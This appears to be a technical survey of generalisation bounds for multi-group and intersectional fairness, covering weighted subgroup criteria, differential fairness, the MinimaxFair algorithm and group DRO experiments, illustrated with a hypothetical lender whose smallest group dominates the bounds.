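Checking fairness for only a short list of groups can miss serious unfairness. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) give the example of a population that is half men and half women, and half black and half white, with race independent of gender. A classifier that approves only black men and white women approves half of each gender and half of each race, but no black women or white men.

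Testing every combination of attributes is difficult because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that most methods for single attributes fail on combinations because each combination has so few examples. A developer also cannot demand fairness for every conceivable set of people, since the people a classifier gets wrong form a set with an error rate of 100 per cent. Kearns and colleagues instead considered a limited class G of groups, each defined by a rule on the protected attributes, and required G to have a finite VC dimension.

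Their criterion multiplies each group's violation by its mass. A classifier h satisfies it at level γ if, for every group g in G,

P(g) · |P(h approves) − P(h approves | g)| ≤ γ.

In the example, Black women make up a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 points below the average, so their weighted violation is 12.5 points. A similar criterion for false positives multiplies the gap in false positive rates by the share of the population that belongs to the group and has a negative outcome. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the weight lets a developer ignore small groups, but argue that it is necessary because the rates are estimated from samples.

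In return they get a bound that holds for all classifiers and all groups at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted violation in the sample differs from the true one by at most

sqrt( ((d_H + d_G) ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

up to constants and further logarithms, where d_H and d_G are the VC dimensions of H and G. The size of g does not appear.

### The intersection class

The weight makes the proof possible because it removes the conditional probability. Multiplying out gives

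P(g) · |P(h approves) − P(h approves | g)| = |P(g) · P(h approves) − P(h approves and g)|.

The right-hand side contains only three probabilities, all over the whole population: that a person belongs to g, that h approves the person, and that both are true. The 1971 theorem already covers the first two events, which come from G and H. For the joint event, Kearns and colleagues define the intersection class, which contains every rule "h AND g", and show that its VC dimension is not much larger than d_H + d_G.

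They do this by counting labellings. The labels that h and g give to n points determine the labels that "h AND g" gives them, so the intersection class produces at most as many labellings as the number for H times the number for G. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, this product grows no faster than n to the power d_H + d_G. Shattering n points takes 2ⁿ labellings, so the intersection class cannot shatter them once n exceeds d_H + d_G by more than a logarithmic factor. For example, if H and G each consist of lines in a plane, the intersection class has at most 1.8 trillion labellings of 200 people, far fewer than the 2²⁰⁰ needed to shatter them.

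The argument also works for errors. Replacing "h approves" with "h is wrong" leaves the number of labellings unchanged, so the weighted group error converges at the same rate.

Under the bound, covering many groups takes little extra data. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have about a million combinations, but the sample needed for a given weighted accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. A sample of 10,000 people would leave at least 99 per cent of the combinations empty. The guarantee still covers the empty ones, because each is almost certainly so rare that its weighted violation is close to zero however the classifier treats its members.

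Most of the paper deals with computation. Kearns and colleagues prove that even checking a fixed classifier against all the groups in G is computationally hard in the worst case, and they use heuristics in practice. They tested their algorithm on 1,994 American communities, using 122 features to predict high rates of violent crime. The groups were all those that a linear rule could define using 18 of the features, mostly about race. The models ranged from about 21 per cent error with no measured unfairness to 12 per cent error with a weighted violation of 2.5 points.

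Kearns and colleagues measured all this on the training data, which they treated as the whole population. Their theorem could not have shown that the results generalise. With VC dimensions of 123 and 19, its bound is 74 points even without the constants, while a weighted violation can never exceed 25 points. The violation is P(g) times the distance between the group's rate and the overall rate, and this product is largest when the group is half the population.

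### The objection that the weight discounts minorities

In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) object that the weight reduces the influence of the groups that most need protection. In their example, a classifier gives the favourable outcome to 80 per cent of a majority and 10 per cent of a minority. If the minority is half the population, its weighted violation is 17.5 points. If it is 1 per cent, the violation is 0.7 points, although the classifier treats its members the same in both cases.

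*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) adds that some groups are too small to fail the test. Rates can differ by at most 100 points, so a group whose mass is below γ always passes. Even with γ as low as 0.2 points, the lender could turn down every member of group C and still pass. A group may also look small only because the data underrepresent it.

*COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) defends the weight with the example of a subgroup that has a single member. That person has to be in one cluster, so the subgroup's distribution always looks extremely uneven, and without a weight it could determine the fairness score of the whole clustering. The example is a good reason to distrust figures from tiny samples, but it does not justify this weight, because reliability depends on how many members a group has in the sample, while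 the weight depends on the group's share. In a sample of ten million, a group with a mass of 1 per cent has 100,000 members. A developer can measure its rates precisely, but the criterion still divides its violation by a hundred. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) instead uses a threshold on sample size, which is the right quantity, though groups below the threshold are left without protection.

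Foulds and colleagues accept that someone who wants to maximise total welfare could defend the weighted criterion, since a violation in a large group affects more people. Their own criterion, differential fairness, does not weight groups by size. It compares the probability of each outcome between every pair of intersectional groups, such as black women and white men, and requires the ratio to lie between e^(−s) and e^s for some small s. In the example above, s is ln 8, or about 2.1, whatever the size of the minority. A bound for the smallest intersections also covers the larger groups that contain them, because a large group's rate is an average of the rates of its parts.

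Without the weight, each group needs enough data of its own. Foulds and colleagues prove that a group's rate in the sample is within about

sqrt( (d ln m + ln(1/δ)) / m )

of its true rate for every classifier in H, where m is the number of examples from that group alone. They call this "the price of removing the minority-biasing term". They consider it affordable because they have in mind two or three attributes and between 4 and 32 intersections, not the vast classes of groups that Kearns and colleagues wanted to cover.

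Small groups make the estimates less reliable than the formula suggests, because the formula bounds differences between rates and the criterion uses ratios. If the lender approves one member of a group of 200 instead of four, the rate changes by only 1.5 percentage points, but its ratio to any other group's rate changes by a factor of four. If the lender approves none, the ratio is infinite or zero. Foulds and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a small artificial count to every outcome in every group.

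They tested the criterion on American census data from 1994, with groups by race, gender and nationality. Adding a penalty on s to the training of a neural network reduced s from 1.65 to 0.43 for the network's predicted probabilities. Accuracy fell from 83.9 to 81.1 per cent. For its yes-or-no predictions, s fell only from 2.12 to 1.60, which still allows one group a fivefold advantage over another. With a penalty on the weighted violation instead, s was 1.84. On the COMPAS arrest records, the weighted penalty did not reduce the weighted violations of small groups, while the penalty on s reduced violations for groups of all sizes.

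### From weighted to conditional error

A weighted guarantee does imply something about a group's conditional error, but less than a direct guarantee does. Suppose that the weighted error of every group is within c/sqrt(n) of its true value, where c stands for the VC dimension and the other terms. If we know the group mass p, we can divide by it to get a margin for the conditional error of

c / (p · sqrt(n)).

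Alternatively, we can apply the theory within the group, which has about pn examples. The margin is then

c / sqrt(pn).

The indirect margin is 1/sqrt(p) times as wide as the direct one. For n = 10,000, the margins are:

| Group mass p | Expected examples | Weighted bound divided by p | Direct bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.02c | 0.014c |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1c | 0.032c |
| 1% | 100 | c | 0.1c |
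| 0.1% | 10 | 10c | 0.32c |

The choice hardly matters for a group that makes up half the population. For a group that makes up 1 per cent, the indirect margin is c and the direct margin is c/10. If c is 1, the indirect margin is 100 points, which is useless, and the direct margin is 10 points. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the developer would need 4 million examples with the indirect method and 40,000 with the direct one.

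Division loses so much because the margin c/sqrt(n) has to be wide enough for common events, whose frequencies vary more from sample to sample than those of rare events. The frequency of an event with probability p has a standard deviation of at most sqrt(p/n), and dividing this by p gives 1/sqrt(pn), the direct rate. A bound that accounts for rarity can therefore start from joint events and still reach the direct rate.

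*An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (2019) proves such a bound for all groups in a class at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every conditional frequency is within

sqrt( 1000 · (d ln(8n) + ln(4/δ)) / n_g )

of its true value, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and d is at least as large as both VC dimensions. Ignoring constants, the bound becomes informative once a group's mass reaches about d ln(n)/n. Dividing the 1971 bound by the mass requires about sqrt(d/n). For d = 3 and n = 10,000, these are 0.3 and 1.7 per cent.

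The bound includes the factor ln(8n) because it covers so many groups. The paper gives an example with n equally common types of people, each of which counts as a group, and an outcome decided by a coin toss. In a sample of n, there is a reasonable chance that some type appears several times, always with the same outcome, so its sample rate is 0 or 100 per cent while its true rate is 50. A bound that depended only on n_g would fail for that type.

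The constant of 1,000 is a more serious obstacle in practice. With d = 3, δ = 0.05 and a whole sample of n = 10,000, a group would need more than 38,000 examples before the bound fell below 100 points. A developer with a short, fixed list of groups can avoid this constant by applying the 1971 bound to each group's own examples, as the minimax theorem of 2021 does. Multi-group learning, however, deals with classes of many overlapping groups.

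## The per-group bound and the gap in minimax error (2020 and 2021)

The 2021 minimax theorem appears in a brief passage of *Minimax Group Fairness*, a paper mostly about an algorithm for reaching the minimax objective. In that passage, Diana and colleagues work out what the groups' separate margins imply for the highest group error. Their bound on the minimax gap depends almost entirely on the number of examples from the sample's smallest group.

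### Choosing among efficient classifiers

In their 2020 paper, Martinez and colleagues treat each group's true error as a separate objective. A classifier is Pareto-efficient if no other classifier in H is at least as good for every group and better for one. They choose the efficient classifier whose highest group error is lowest. With two groups, this is also the efficient classifier with the smallest difference between the groups' errors. With three groups, the two can differ. If one classifier has errors of 10, 20 and 30 per cent and another has 12, 15 and 31, the first has the lower maximum but a larger difference between its highest and lowest errors.

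A developer can find efficient classifiers by giving each group a weight and minimising the weighted sum of the group errors. Any set of positive weights leads to an efficient classifier. When the class and the loss are both convex, every efficient classifier is the solution for some set of weights, so the developer can search over one weight per group instead of over H. The paper's algorithm, APStar, trains a classifier, finds the groups whose error is at or above the best maximum so far, moves weight towards them and trains again.

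For squared loss, they also derive the best predictor when data are unlimited. For an applicant with file x, it predicts an average of the groups' repayment probabilities for that file. Each group counts in proportion to its weight times the frequency of x among its members. A group loses accuracy only where its probability differs from this average. The groups do not conflict if the same file implies the same chance of repayment in all of them, or if the file reveals which group the applicant belongs to. To use the formula, however, a lender would need to know the repayment probability for every file in every group, and 200 records give little information about those probabilities for group C.

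Martinez and colleagues' largest test of unequal groups was to predict deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. They formed eight groups by age, ethnicity and outcome, the smallest with 0.4 per cent of the patients. A model trained in the ordinary way was right for 89.5 per cent of patients overall but only 19 per cent of those in the worst group. Sampling all groups equally during training raised the worst group's accuracy to 66.8 per cent, and the minimax method raised it to 72.6 per cent, while overall accuracy fell to 76.2 per cent. Their theorems concern true group errors and do not establish how closely the errors in a sample match the true ones.

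### A game between a learner and a regulator

Diana and colleagues proposed a different algorithm, MinimaxFair, and proved how many rounds it needs. They describe it as a game between a learner, who wants low error, and a regulator, who decides how much each group's error counts.

1. The regulator gives each group a weight equal to its share of the sample.
2. The learner picks the classifier in H with the lowest weighted sum of sample errors.
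3. The regulator multiplies the weight of each group i by exp(η·ε_i(h)), where h is the learner's choice and η is a step size. Groups with high errors gain weight relative to the others.
4. After T rounds of steps 2 and 3, the output is a randomised model that draws one of the learner's T choices with equal probability.

Suppose the class contains only the lender's original classifier, with errors of 8, 12 and 35 per cent on groups A, B and C, and the alternative, with errors of 9, 13 and 22 per cent. Group C starts with a weight of 0.19 per cent, so the learner picks the original. The alternative raises the error on A and B by one point each and lowers it on C by 13 points, so the learner switches once C's weight passes one fourteenth, or 7.1 per cent. With a step size of 0.04, this takes 346 rounds. C still has the highest error after the switch, so its weight keeps growing and the learner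 stays with the alternative. After 5,493 rounds, the output uses the original with a probability of 6.3 per cent. Its error on C is 22.8 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the best model in the class.

The proof that this works in general is short. Scale the weights so that they sum to one. In every round, the learner's weighted error is no higher than that of the best randomised model, which in turn cannot exceed that model's highest group error. The regulator's rule, known as exponential weights, has a guarantee of its own: over T rounds, the learner's average weighted error is at most sqrt(ln K/(2T)) below its average error on any single group, where K is the number of groups. A group's average error over the rounds is exactly the output model's error on that group. It follows that no group's error exceeds the lowest achievable maximum in the sample by more than

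sqrt( ln K / (2T) ).

For three groups and an excess of one percentage point, T is 5,493.

This count assumes the regulator starts with equal weights. If the weights start at the groups' shares, as in step 1, the same argument gives ln(1/p) instead of ln K, where p is the smallest group's share. The lender would then need about 31,300 rounds for the same guarantee, because the regulator has to raise C's weight from almost zero.

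The proof also assumes that the learner can always find the model with the lowest weighted error. This is possible for linear regression with squared loss. Minimising classification error is computationally hard, so Diana and colleagues use substitutes such as logistic regression and call the algorithm a "principled heuristic" in that case.

### The bound and its proof

All the errors in the game are sample errors. Theorem 4 of the paper connects them to true errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap of every model on group i is at most of the order of

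sqrt( (ln(1/δ) + d ln n_i) / n_i ),

where d is the VC dimension of H. As a consequence, the minimax gap is at most of the order of

**max over i of sqrt( (ln(K/δ) + d ln n_i) / n_i ).**

The proof has four steps, and the explicit constants of the 1971 bound fit into it directly.

*One group.* Within group i, the 1971 theorem applies with n_i in place of n. If we allow a failure probability of δ/K, every classifier in H has a generalisation gap on group i of at most

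β_i = sqrt( (8/n_i) · ( d ln(2e·n_i/d) + ln(4K/δ) ) ).

Each of the K statements fails with probability at most δ/K, so by the union bound they all hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The union bound does not require independence, so the groups may overlap. One person can count as a woman, as a Samoan borrower and as a Samoan woman. Adding groups widens the margin only slightly. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the margin for a group of 5,000 is 36.5 points if it is the only group, 36.8 with three groups and 38.0 with a thousand.

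*Randomised models.* Let a model draw classifier h_j with probability α_j. Since its error on a group is the average of its classifiers' errors there, its gap on group i is

| Σ α_j (ε_i(h_j) − ε′_i(h_j)) | ≤ Σ α_j |ε_i(h_j) − ε′_i(h_j)| ≤ β_i.

The margin does not depend on the number of classifiers in the mixture, so running MinimaxFair for more rounds does not widen it. If the lender replaces the random draw with a weighted vote, the margin no longer applies, because a vote among lines can have a much more complicated boundary than any one line. The vote's true error on group i is still at most twice that of the randomised model.

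At this step in the paper's appendix, Diana and colleagues make a small mistake by writing that the mixture belongs to H "by convexity of H". It belongs to the set of probability distributions over H. For example, a fifty-fifty mixture of two lines is not a line, because it gives a random answer to every applicant on whom the two lines disagree. The mistake is harmless because the averaging argument uses only the gaps of the individual classifiers. Their *Lexicographically Fair Learning* states the theorem correctly, for all distributions over H and with the union bound over groups included.

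*From group errors to their maximum.* The worst group in the sample may not be the worst group in the population, so we cannot simply compare one group's two errors. But for any two lists of numbers a_1, …, a_K and b_1, …, b_K,

|max a_i − max b_i| ≤ max |a_i − b_i|.

To see this, let j be the group with the largest a. Then max a_i = a_j ≤ b_j + |a_j − b_j| ≤ max b_i + max |a_i − b_i|. Swapping the two lists gives the other direction. In the earlier example where the worst group changed, the minimax gap was 7 points and the largest generalisation gap was 8.

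The minimax gap is therefore at most the largest β_i, and this is always the margin of the smallest group. The derivative of (ln(K/δ) + d ln n)/n is

( d − ln(K/δ) − d ln n ) / n²,

which is negative once ln n exceeds 1, and so for every n of 3 or more. The explicit formula likewise falls as n_i grows, as long as 2n_i is at least d. All groups share the same d, K and δ, so their margins differ only through n_i. On a conference poster about the paper, Diana and colleagues put it in these terms: the sample size of the smallest group dominates the bound.

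### Why the changing weights do not matter

The 1971 bound concerns unweighted samples, but MinimaxFair trains on samples weighted by the regulator, which may seem to invalidate the theorem. In the two-classifier example, each member of C counts 42 times as much as a member of A by the time the learner switches classifiers. In the last rounds, almost all the weight is on C.

But the margins cover every classifier in H at once, so they hold for whichever one the learner picks, under any weights and after any number of rounds. The generalisation guarantee therefore also holds if the learner uses logistic regression in place of exact minimisation, as long as its choices come from H, though the optimisation guarantee may then fail.

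The weights can still change the actual gap. They make the learner choose its classifier largely to fit C's 200 records, so the gap on C may be closer to the limit β_C than under ordinary training.

### The lender's margins

The margins below are in percentage points, for a class with d = 10 (such as linear rules with nine features), K = 3 and δ = 0.05. The last column gives Hoeffding's margin for a single classifier that the lender fixed before seeing the data, and it also holds for all three groups at once.

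| Group | Examples n_i | Any model from the class (β_i) | One fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 9.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 5,000 | 36.8 | 2.2 |
| C | 200 | 145 | 10.9 |

The bound on the minimax gap is the largest entry in the third column, 145 points. No gap can exceed 100 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the lender's minimax error. Discarding 95 per cent of A's records or collecting ten million more would not change the bound.

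A group needs 491 examples before its margin falls below 100 points. For a margin of 5 points, the smallest group, C, needs about 412,000. If the lender keeps drawing applicants from the whole population, of which C makes up 0.19 per cent, it will need about 217 million records to include that many members of C.

These figures come from the loose explicit formula, so the actual gap may be small with far less data. Diana and colleagues state their theorem only up to a constant, so such figures can't be calculated from it alone.

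### The gap and the distance from the best model

The theorem bounds the minimax gap. A lender may also want to know how much worse its model is than the best one it could have found, but establishing that requires a further argument.

Write M(p) for the highest group error of a model p in the sample, M′(p) for its highest true group error, and β for the largest of the margins β_i. Let p̂ be the model that MinimaxFair returns, with an optimisation error of at most e, and let p* be the randomised model with the lowest highest true group error. Then

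M′(p̂) ≤ M(p̂) + β ≤ M(p*) + e + β ≤ M′(p*) + e + 2β.

The learned model's highest true error is within 2β + e of the best achievable. If the smallest group has 412,000 people and e is one percentage point, the minimax gap is at most 5 points, and the learned model's highest true error is at most 11 points above the best achievable.

The second β in this chain is larger than necessary. The best model p* depends only on the population, so it is fixed before the lender draws the sample, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it with a far smaller margin. In the example that margin is 0.2 points, which reduces the excess to 6.2 points if we let the total failure probability rise to 10 per cent. The first β has to stay because p̂ depends on the sample.

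Either quantity can be small while the other is large. A rule that approves everybody has a small gap between training and true error on a reasonably large sample, because nobody fitted it to the data, but it may be far from the best rule. Conversely, a model's highest group error might be 10 per cent in training but truly 30 per cent, when no model can do better than 29. The lender would then have an almost optimal model but a badly misleading estimate of its error.

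### When the smallest group does not decide the gap

The smallest group dominates the bound algebraically, but it does not necessarily determine the actual gap. The bound is an upper limit for the worst population, and a small group's error on the sample may be close to its true error, either by luck or because H contains few classifiers that could fit chance patterns in its data.

A small group may also be irrelevant because the model does well on it. When every group's gap is within its margin β_i, the highest true error lies between

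max over i of (ε_i − β_i) and max over i of (ε_i + β_i).

If a group's upper limit ε_i + β_i is below the first of these values, that group cannot have the highest true error, even if its margin is wide. Suppose the lender tests a fixed classifier on fresh records, with the same group sizes as before, and finds errors of 8 per cent in A, 35 in B and 5 in C. With the margins for one fixed classifier, C's true error is at most 15.9 per cent and B's is at least 32.8. B therefore has the highest true error, between 32.8 and 37.2 per cent, so the minimax gap is at most 2.2 points. C's margin of 10.9 points does not affect this interval. With the lender's original errors of 8, 12 and 35 per cent, C is the worst group, and the interval for the highest true error is 24.1 to 45.9 per cent.

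One well-measured group with a high error is enough to establish the lower end of the interval for a model's highest group error. Establishing the upper end requires an upper limit on the error of every group. A worst-group guarantee depends on the upper end, which is why small groups matter so much to it.

After training, a developer can seldom dismiss a small group in this way. A low error on C's training records may only show that the class is flexible enough to fit 200 people, and with d = 10 the uniform margin cannot rule that out. Diana and colleagues also explain that at an efficient solution to the minimax problem, one group's error can fall only if another's rises, so the regulator usually pushes errors together until at least two groups share the maximum. A small group that is hard to predict will often be one of them.

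### Counting the right people

The relevant sample size also depends on the kind of error. Suppose the lender cares most about approving applicants who then default. If approval is the positive prediction, the relevant measure is the false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters whom the classifier approves. Only the group's would-be defaulters count towards the sample size for this rate. If 60 of C's 200 members would default, as in the equalised odds example, the margin for a fixed classifier on C rises from 10.9 to 20.0 points.

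The group with the fewest members may not have the fewest true negatives. If only 50 of B's 5,000 members would default, B has the widest margin, at 21.9 points, although it is 25 times the size of C. When a developer reports several kinds of error, a different group may limit the guarantee for each.

Minimising the highest false positive rate alone is pointless, because a classifier that rejects everyone has a false positive rate of zero in every group. Diana and colleagues instead minimise overall error while keeping every group's false positive rate below a chosen limit. In their second algorithm, MinimaxFairRelaxed, the regulator raises a group's penalty in proportion to how far its error exceeds the limit. For ordinary group errors with three groups and a tolerance of 5 points, the proven number of rounds is about 16.5 million, compared with 220 for MinimaxFair. The generalisation argument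 still applies once the count of true negatives replaces n_i.

### Guarantees for the second-worst group and beyond

Lexicographic fairness also minimises the second-highest group error and those below it. It is very sensitive to estimation errors, as the example with group errors of 50, 50 and 0 per cent showed. Error margins for the individual groups are therefore not enough to prove that a model that is lexicographically fair on the sample remains so outside it.

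The inequality for maxima extends to every rank. If two lists differ by at most β in each entry, their j-th highest values also differ by at most β. At least j entries of the first list are as large as its j-th highest value, and the corresponding entries of the second list are at most β lower, so the second list's j-th highest value is at most β below the first's. Swapping the lists proves the other direction. A model's second-highest or third-highest error is therefore as reliable as its highest. However, the target at each rank, which is the lowest value that any admissible model can reach, is unstable.

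Diana and colleagues dealt with this by changing the definition to let the developer relax the requirement at each rank by up to α. A model counts as approximately fair if it passes under at least one choice of relaxations. In the example, the classifier with errors of 50, 50 and 0 per cent passes with no relaxation, and the mixture with errors of just over 50, 25 and 25 per cent passes with a small relaxation. The definition is stable because it accepts both, but it is also weaker than its name suggests. A developer who knows only that a model is approximately fair cannot tell whether the third group's error is near 0 or near 25 per cent.

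Under this definition, a model that is fair to within α in the sample is fair to within α + 2β in the population, where β is the largest margin of any group. The smallest group must then have of the order of

( d ln n + ln(K/δ) ) / α²

examples for the tolerance to no more than double. This is the same dependence as for minimax fairness. A small group with a low error is harder to dismiss here, however, because every group occupies some rank.

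The algorithms of Diana and colleagues satisfy a slightly different approximate definition, which limits the sum of the j highest errors instead of the j-th highest alone. Sums are easier to optimise, since a mixture of two models that satisfy such a limit also satisfies it. But a sum of j errors can differ from its population value by up to jβ, so the loss from sample to population is 2ℓβ when the developer controls the first ℓ ranks. For the lender, with three ranks and an acceptable loss of 10 points, the required size of the smallest group rises from 412,000 to about 4.4 million. Diana and colleagues do not know exactly how the two approximate definitions are related.

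The smallest group also affects computing time, because the number of rounds in the classification algorithm is proportional to n³ divided by the square of that group's size. With the lender's data and a tolerance of 10 points, the first rank alone would take about 10^17 rounds, so the proven running time isn't a useful estimate of how long the algorithm takes in practice.

### When applicants respond to the rule

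The same argument covers people who change their behaviour to suit the classifier. An applicant might open another credit card because a larger credit limit improves the score, without becoming more likely to repay. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) gives each group its own cost of making such changes. The lender publishes a classifier, applicants alter their files if approval is worth the cost, and each group's error is measured after these changes.

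The VC dimension of H no longer measures flexibility correctly, because the final decision depends on how people respond. The paper instead uses the strategic VC dimension, which is the VC dimension of the rules that map an applicant's original file and group to the final decision. For linear rules with k features and manipulation costs proportional to distance, it is k + 1, the same as without manipulation. If d now denotes the strategic VC dimension, the learned model's highest true group error is within γ of the best achievable when the smallest group has on the order of (d ln n + ln(K/δ))/γ² examples. This bounds the excess over the best model, not the minimax gap.

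The averaging step in the proof for randomised models requires a mixture's error to equal the average of its classifiers' errors. This fails if applicants know only the probabilities with which the lender will draw its classifier, because they then respond to the whole mixture. Diana and colleagues restore the average by having the lender draw one classifier and publish it first, so that applicants respond to the rule that will judge them.

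For some cost functions, the guarantee holds even if H contains every possible classifier, which the no-free-lunch theorem would otherwise rule out. For these functions, the cost of moving from one file to another depends only on the difference between two scores. Everyone whose cost of reaching the approved region is low enough moves there. A classifier then affects who is approved only through one threshold per group, and the number of groups replaces d in the formula.

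The paper's experiments use far smaller groups than the explicit formula requires. One dataset has 1,000 German borrowers with 19 features, and its smallest group, by sex and marital status, has 50 members. For linear rules on data with 19 features and four groups, the formula's margin falls below 100 points only when the smallest group has about 930 training examples.

Bounds for other kinds of fair learning contain the same quantity. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) studies a method that forms the groups itself during training, and its generalisation theorem assumes a minimum size for each of them. For demographic parity between two groups of n_0 and n_1 people, the bound in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) contains the term

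1/(n_0 + 2) + 1/(n_1 + 2),

which is smallest, for a given total, when the groups are equal. If the lender compares C with everyone else, the term is 0.005, about 130 times its value for two equal groups with the same total, and C's 200 records account for nearly all of it.

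## Training and test error by group in linear models and neural networks (since 2020)

The bound on the minimax gap allows a wide gap when a group is small, but the actual gap may be narrow. Researchers have measured it by comparing training error with error on new data, and they found very different results for linear models and large neural networks.

### Linear models on held-out data

Diana and colleagues compared training and held-out errors on two data sets, withholding a quarter of each from training. The first records how many public bicycles people in Seoul rented in each of 8,760 hours. The groups are the four seasons, and a linear model predicts rentals from 19 features such as the weather. For every season, the training and held-out errors were nearly identical, for both the final minimax model and the intermediate ones.

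This was an easy test because each season has about 1,640 training hours, or about 80 per model coefficient. If the researchers withheld hours at random, most held-out hours also had close neighbours in the training data, with similar weather and demand. The model minimises squared error, which the VC bound does not strictly cover.

The second data set contains 50,790 network connections, grouped by communication protocol. A linear classifier sorts them into normal traffic and attacks. The highest group error was 0.22 per cent in training, for tcp, and 0.29 per cent on the held-out data, for icmp, so the minimax gap was 0.07 percentage points. No group had a generalisation gap above 0.13 points. Most of these gaps were smaller for the minimax model than for the unweighted model of the first round, so shifting weight between groups did not cause overfitting here.

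The explicit formula gives margins far larger than these figures. With 112 features, the VC dimension is 113, and even a group that supplied all of the roughly 38,000 training records would have a margin of 42 points, about 600 times the observed minimax gap. The observed gap is small partly because error rates near zero vary little from sample to sample. It was larger in relative terms, as the highest group error was about a third higher on new data than on the training data.

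Neither data set raises fairness concerns. Diana and colleagues also used four that do, mostly much smaller, but reported only training errors for them because they wanted to show how well their algorithm optimises. The smallest has 395 Portuguese school students, 75 features and two groups, by sex. For linear rules on such data, the formula's margin falls below 100 points only when the smaller group has about 3,400 members. Another data set covers 1,594 American communities, grouped by race, and has 133 features. The minimax model's highest group squared error in training was slightly under 0.02. But a linear model with 133 features can usually fit the outcomes of over 130 communities exactly, so a low error in a small group may not carry over to new communities. The experiments therefore did little to test the theory's main prediction, that small groups can have large gaps between training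 and test error.

### Networks that fit every training example

For large neural networks, the VC bound gives no guarantee at all. They have millions of adjustable weights and can usually fit any labelling of a training sample, so their VC dimension d exceeds every group's sample size. If d is at least 2n_i, the growth function takes its maximum value of 2^(2n_i), and the 1971 bound for group i becomes

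sqrt( 16 ln 2 + (8/n_i) · ln(4/δ) ).

This is more than 333 percentage points however large the group is.

The same flexibility undermines the minimax objective. Any network that fits the training sample perfectly has zero training error on every group, so it is a minimax solution, even if ordinary training found it. In MinimaxFair, the regulator would then multiply each group's weight by exp(0) = 1, leaving the weights unchanged.

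Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem in practice in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest average training loss of any group. This is the minimax objective with a smooth loss in place of the error rate. The algorithm resembles the game between learner and regulator, except that in each round the learner adjusts the network by one small step instead of retraining it.

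They trained standard networks on three data sets:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of birds, which the researchers pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 portraits of celebrities, and the network predicts whether their hair is blond or dark. The smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
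- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences. The network decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The smallest group is 1,521 pairs in which the implication holds and a negation word such as "never" appears.

Each group combines an outcome with an attribute, as in equalised odds. For example, the group error for blond men is the share of them that the network labels dark-haired.

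The table gives the highest group error in per cent, first in training and then on test data.

| Data | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 0.0 → 40.0 | 0.0 → 23.1 |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 64.3 → 78.7 | 2.5 → 15.4 |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 92.9 → 93.3 | 25.8 → 14.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 0.1 → 58.9 | 0.0 → 58.9 |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 59.6 → 62.2 | 6.6 → 13.3 |
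| CelebA | early stopping | 85.8 → 75.0 | 14.9 → 11.7 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 0.1 → 34.3 | 1.0 → 33.6 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 21.4 → 34.0 | 16.7 → 22.3 |

With standard settings, ordinary training left almost no errors in any group of the training data. Overall test error was low on the two image sets, at 2.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 5.2 per cent on CelebA. But the highest group error on test data was 40 per cent on Waterbirds and 59 per cent on CelebA, a difference between groups that a developer could not have seen from training errors alone.

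Group DRO changed almost nothing on CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it reduced the highest test error of any group from 40.0 to 23.1 per cent, although the networks trained with and without it both fitted the training sample perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly, which is hard to reconcile with the Waterbirds result. The objective has the same value for all networks that fit the sample perfectly, but the path of training still affects which of them results.

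Group size alone does not explain the size of these gaps. CelebA has 25 times as many blond men as Waterbirds has waterbirds on land, yet ordinary training did worse on the blond men. The rest of the data also matters. Hair colour in CelebA is correlated with gender, so a network can use signs of gender to predict hair colour and memorise the exceptions. Memorising the 1,387 training images of blond men gives zero training error on them but does not help the network classify new ones.

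### What regularisation changed

Sagawa and colleagues then used two methods to prevent the networks from fitting the sample perfectly. The first was to raise the coefficient of the penalty on large weights from the standard 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The second was to stop training after a few passes through the data.

Under both methods, the choice of objective mattered a great deal. A restricted network has to make some mistakes, and under ordinary training they fall in small groups, where they barely affect the average. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the highest group error under ordinary training rose to 64.3 per cent on training data and 78.7 per cent on test data. Under group DRO, it was 2.5 per cent on training data and 15.4 per cent on test data. Overall test error was 3.4 per cent under group DRO, compared with 2.7 per cent for ordinary training with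 standard settings.

Regularisation and the minimax objective thus solve different problems. The penalty narrowed ordinary training's minimax gap on CelebA from 58.8 points to 2.6, but it did so by raising the training error to the level of the test error, and the highest test error became slightly worse. Only combining the penalty with group DRO gave a low error that also held on new data. The strong penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

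In the early-stopped runs on the two image sets, group DRO's worst-group error was lower on test data than on training data. A minimax method's worst-group error can be either higher or lower on test data than in training. Sagawa and colleagues caution that early stopping is hard to study rigorously because the groups' losses are still changing when training stops.

### A correction for group size

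Even with the strong penalty, the generalisation gap differed greatly between groups. In the group DRO model for Waterbirds it was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Equal training losses therefore did not lead to equal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues responded by minimising, over all networks, the highest value of

(training loss of group g) + C / sqrt(n_g),

where C is a constant that the developer chooses. The added term imitates the bounds of learning theory, with C standing for the flexibility of the network.

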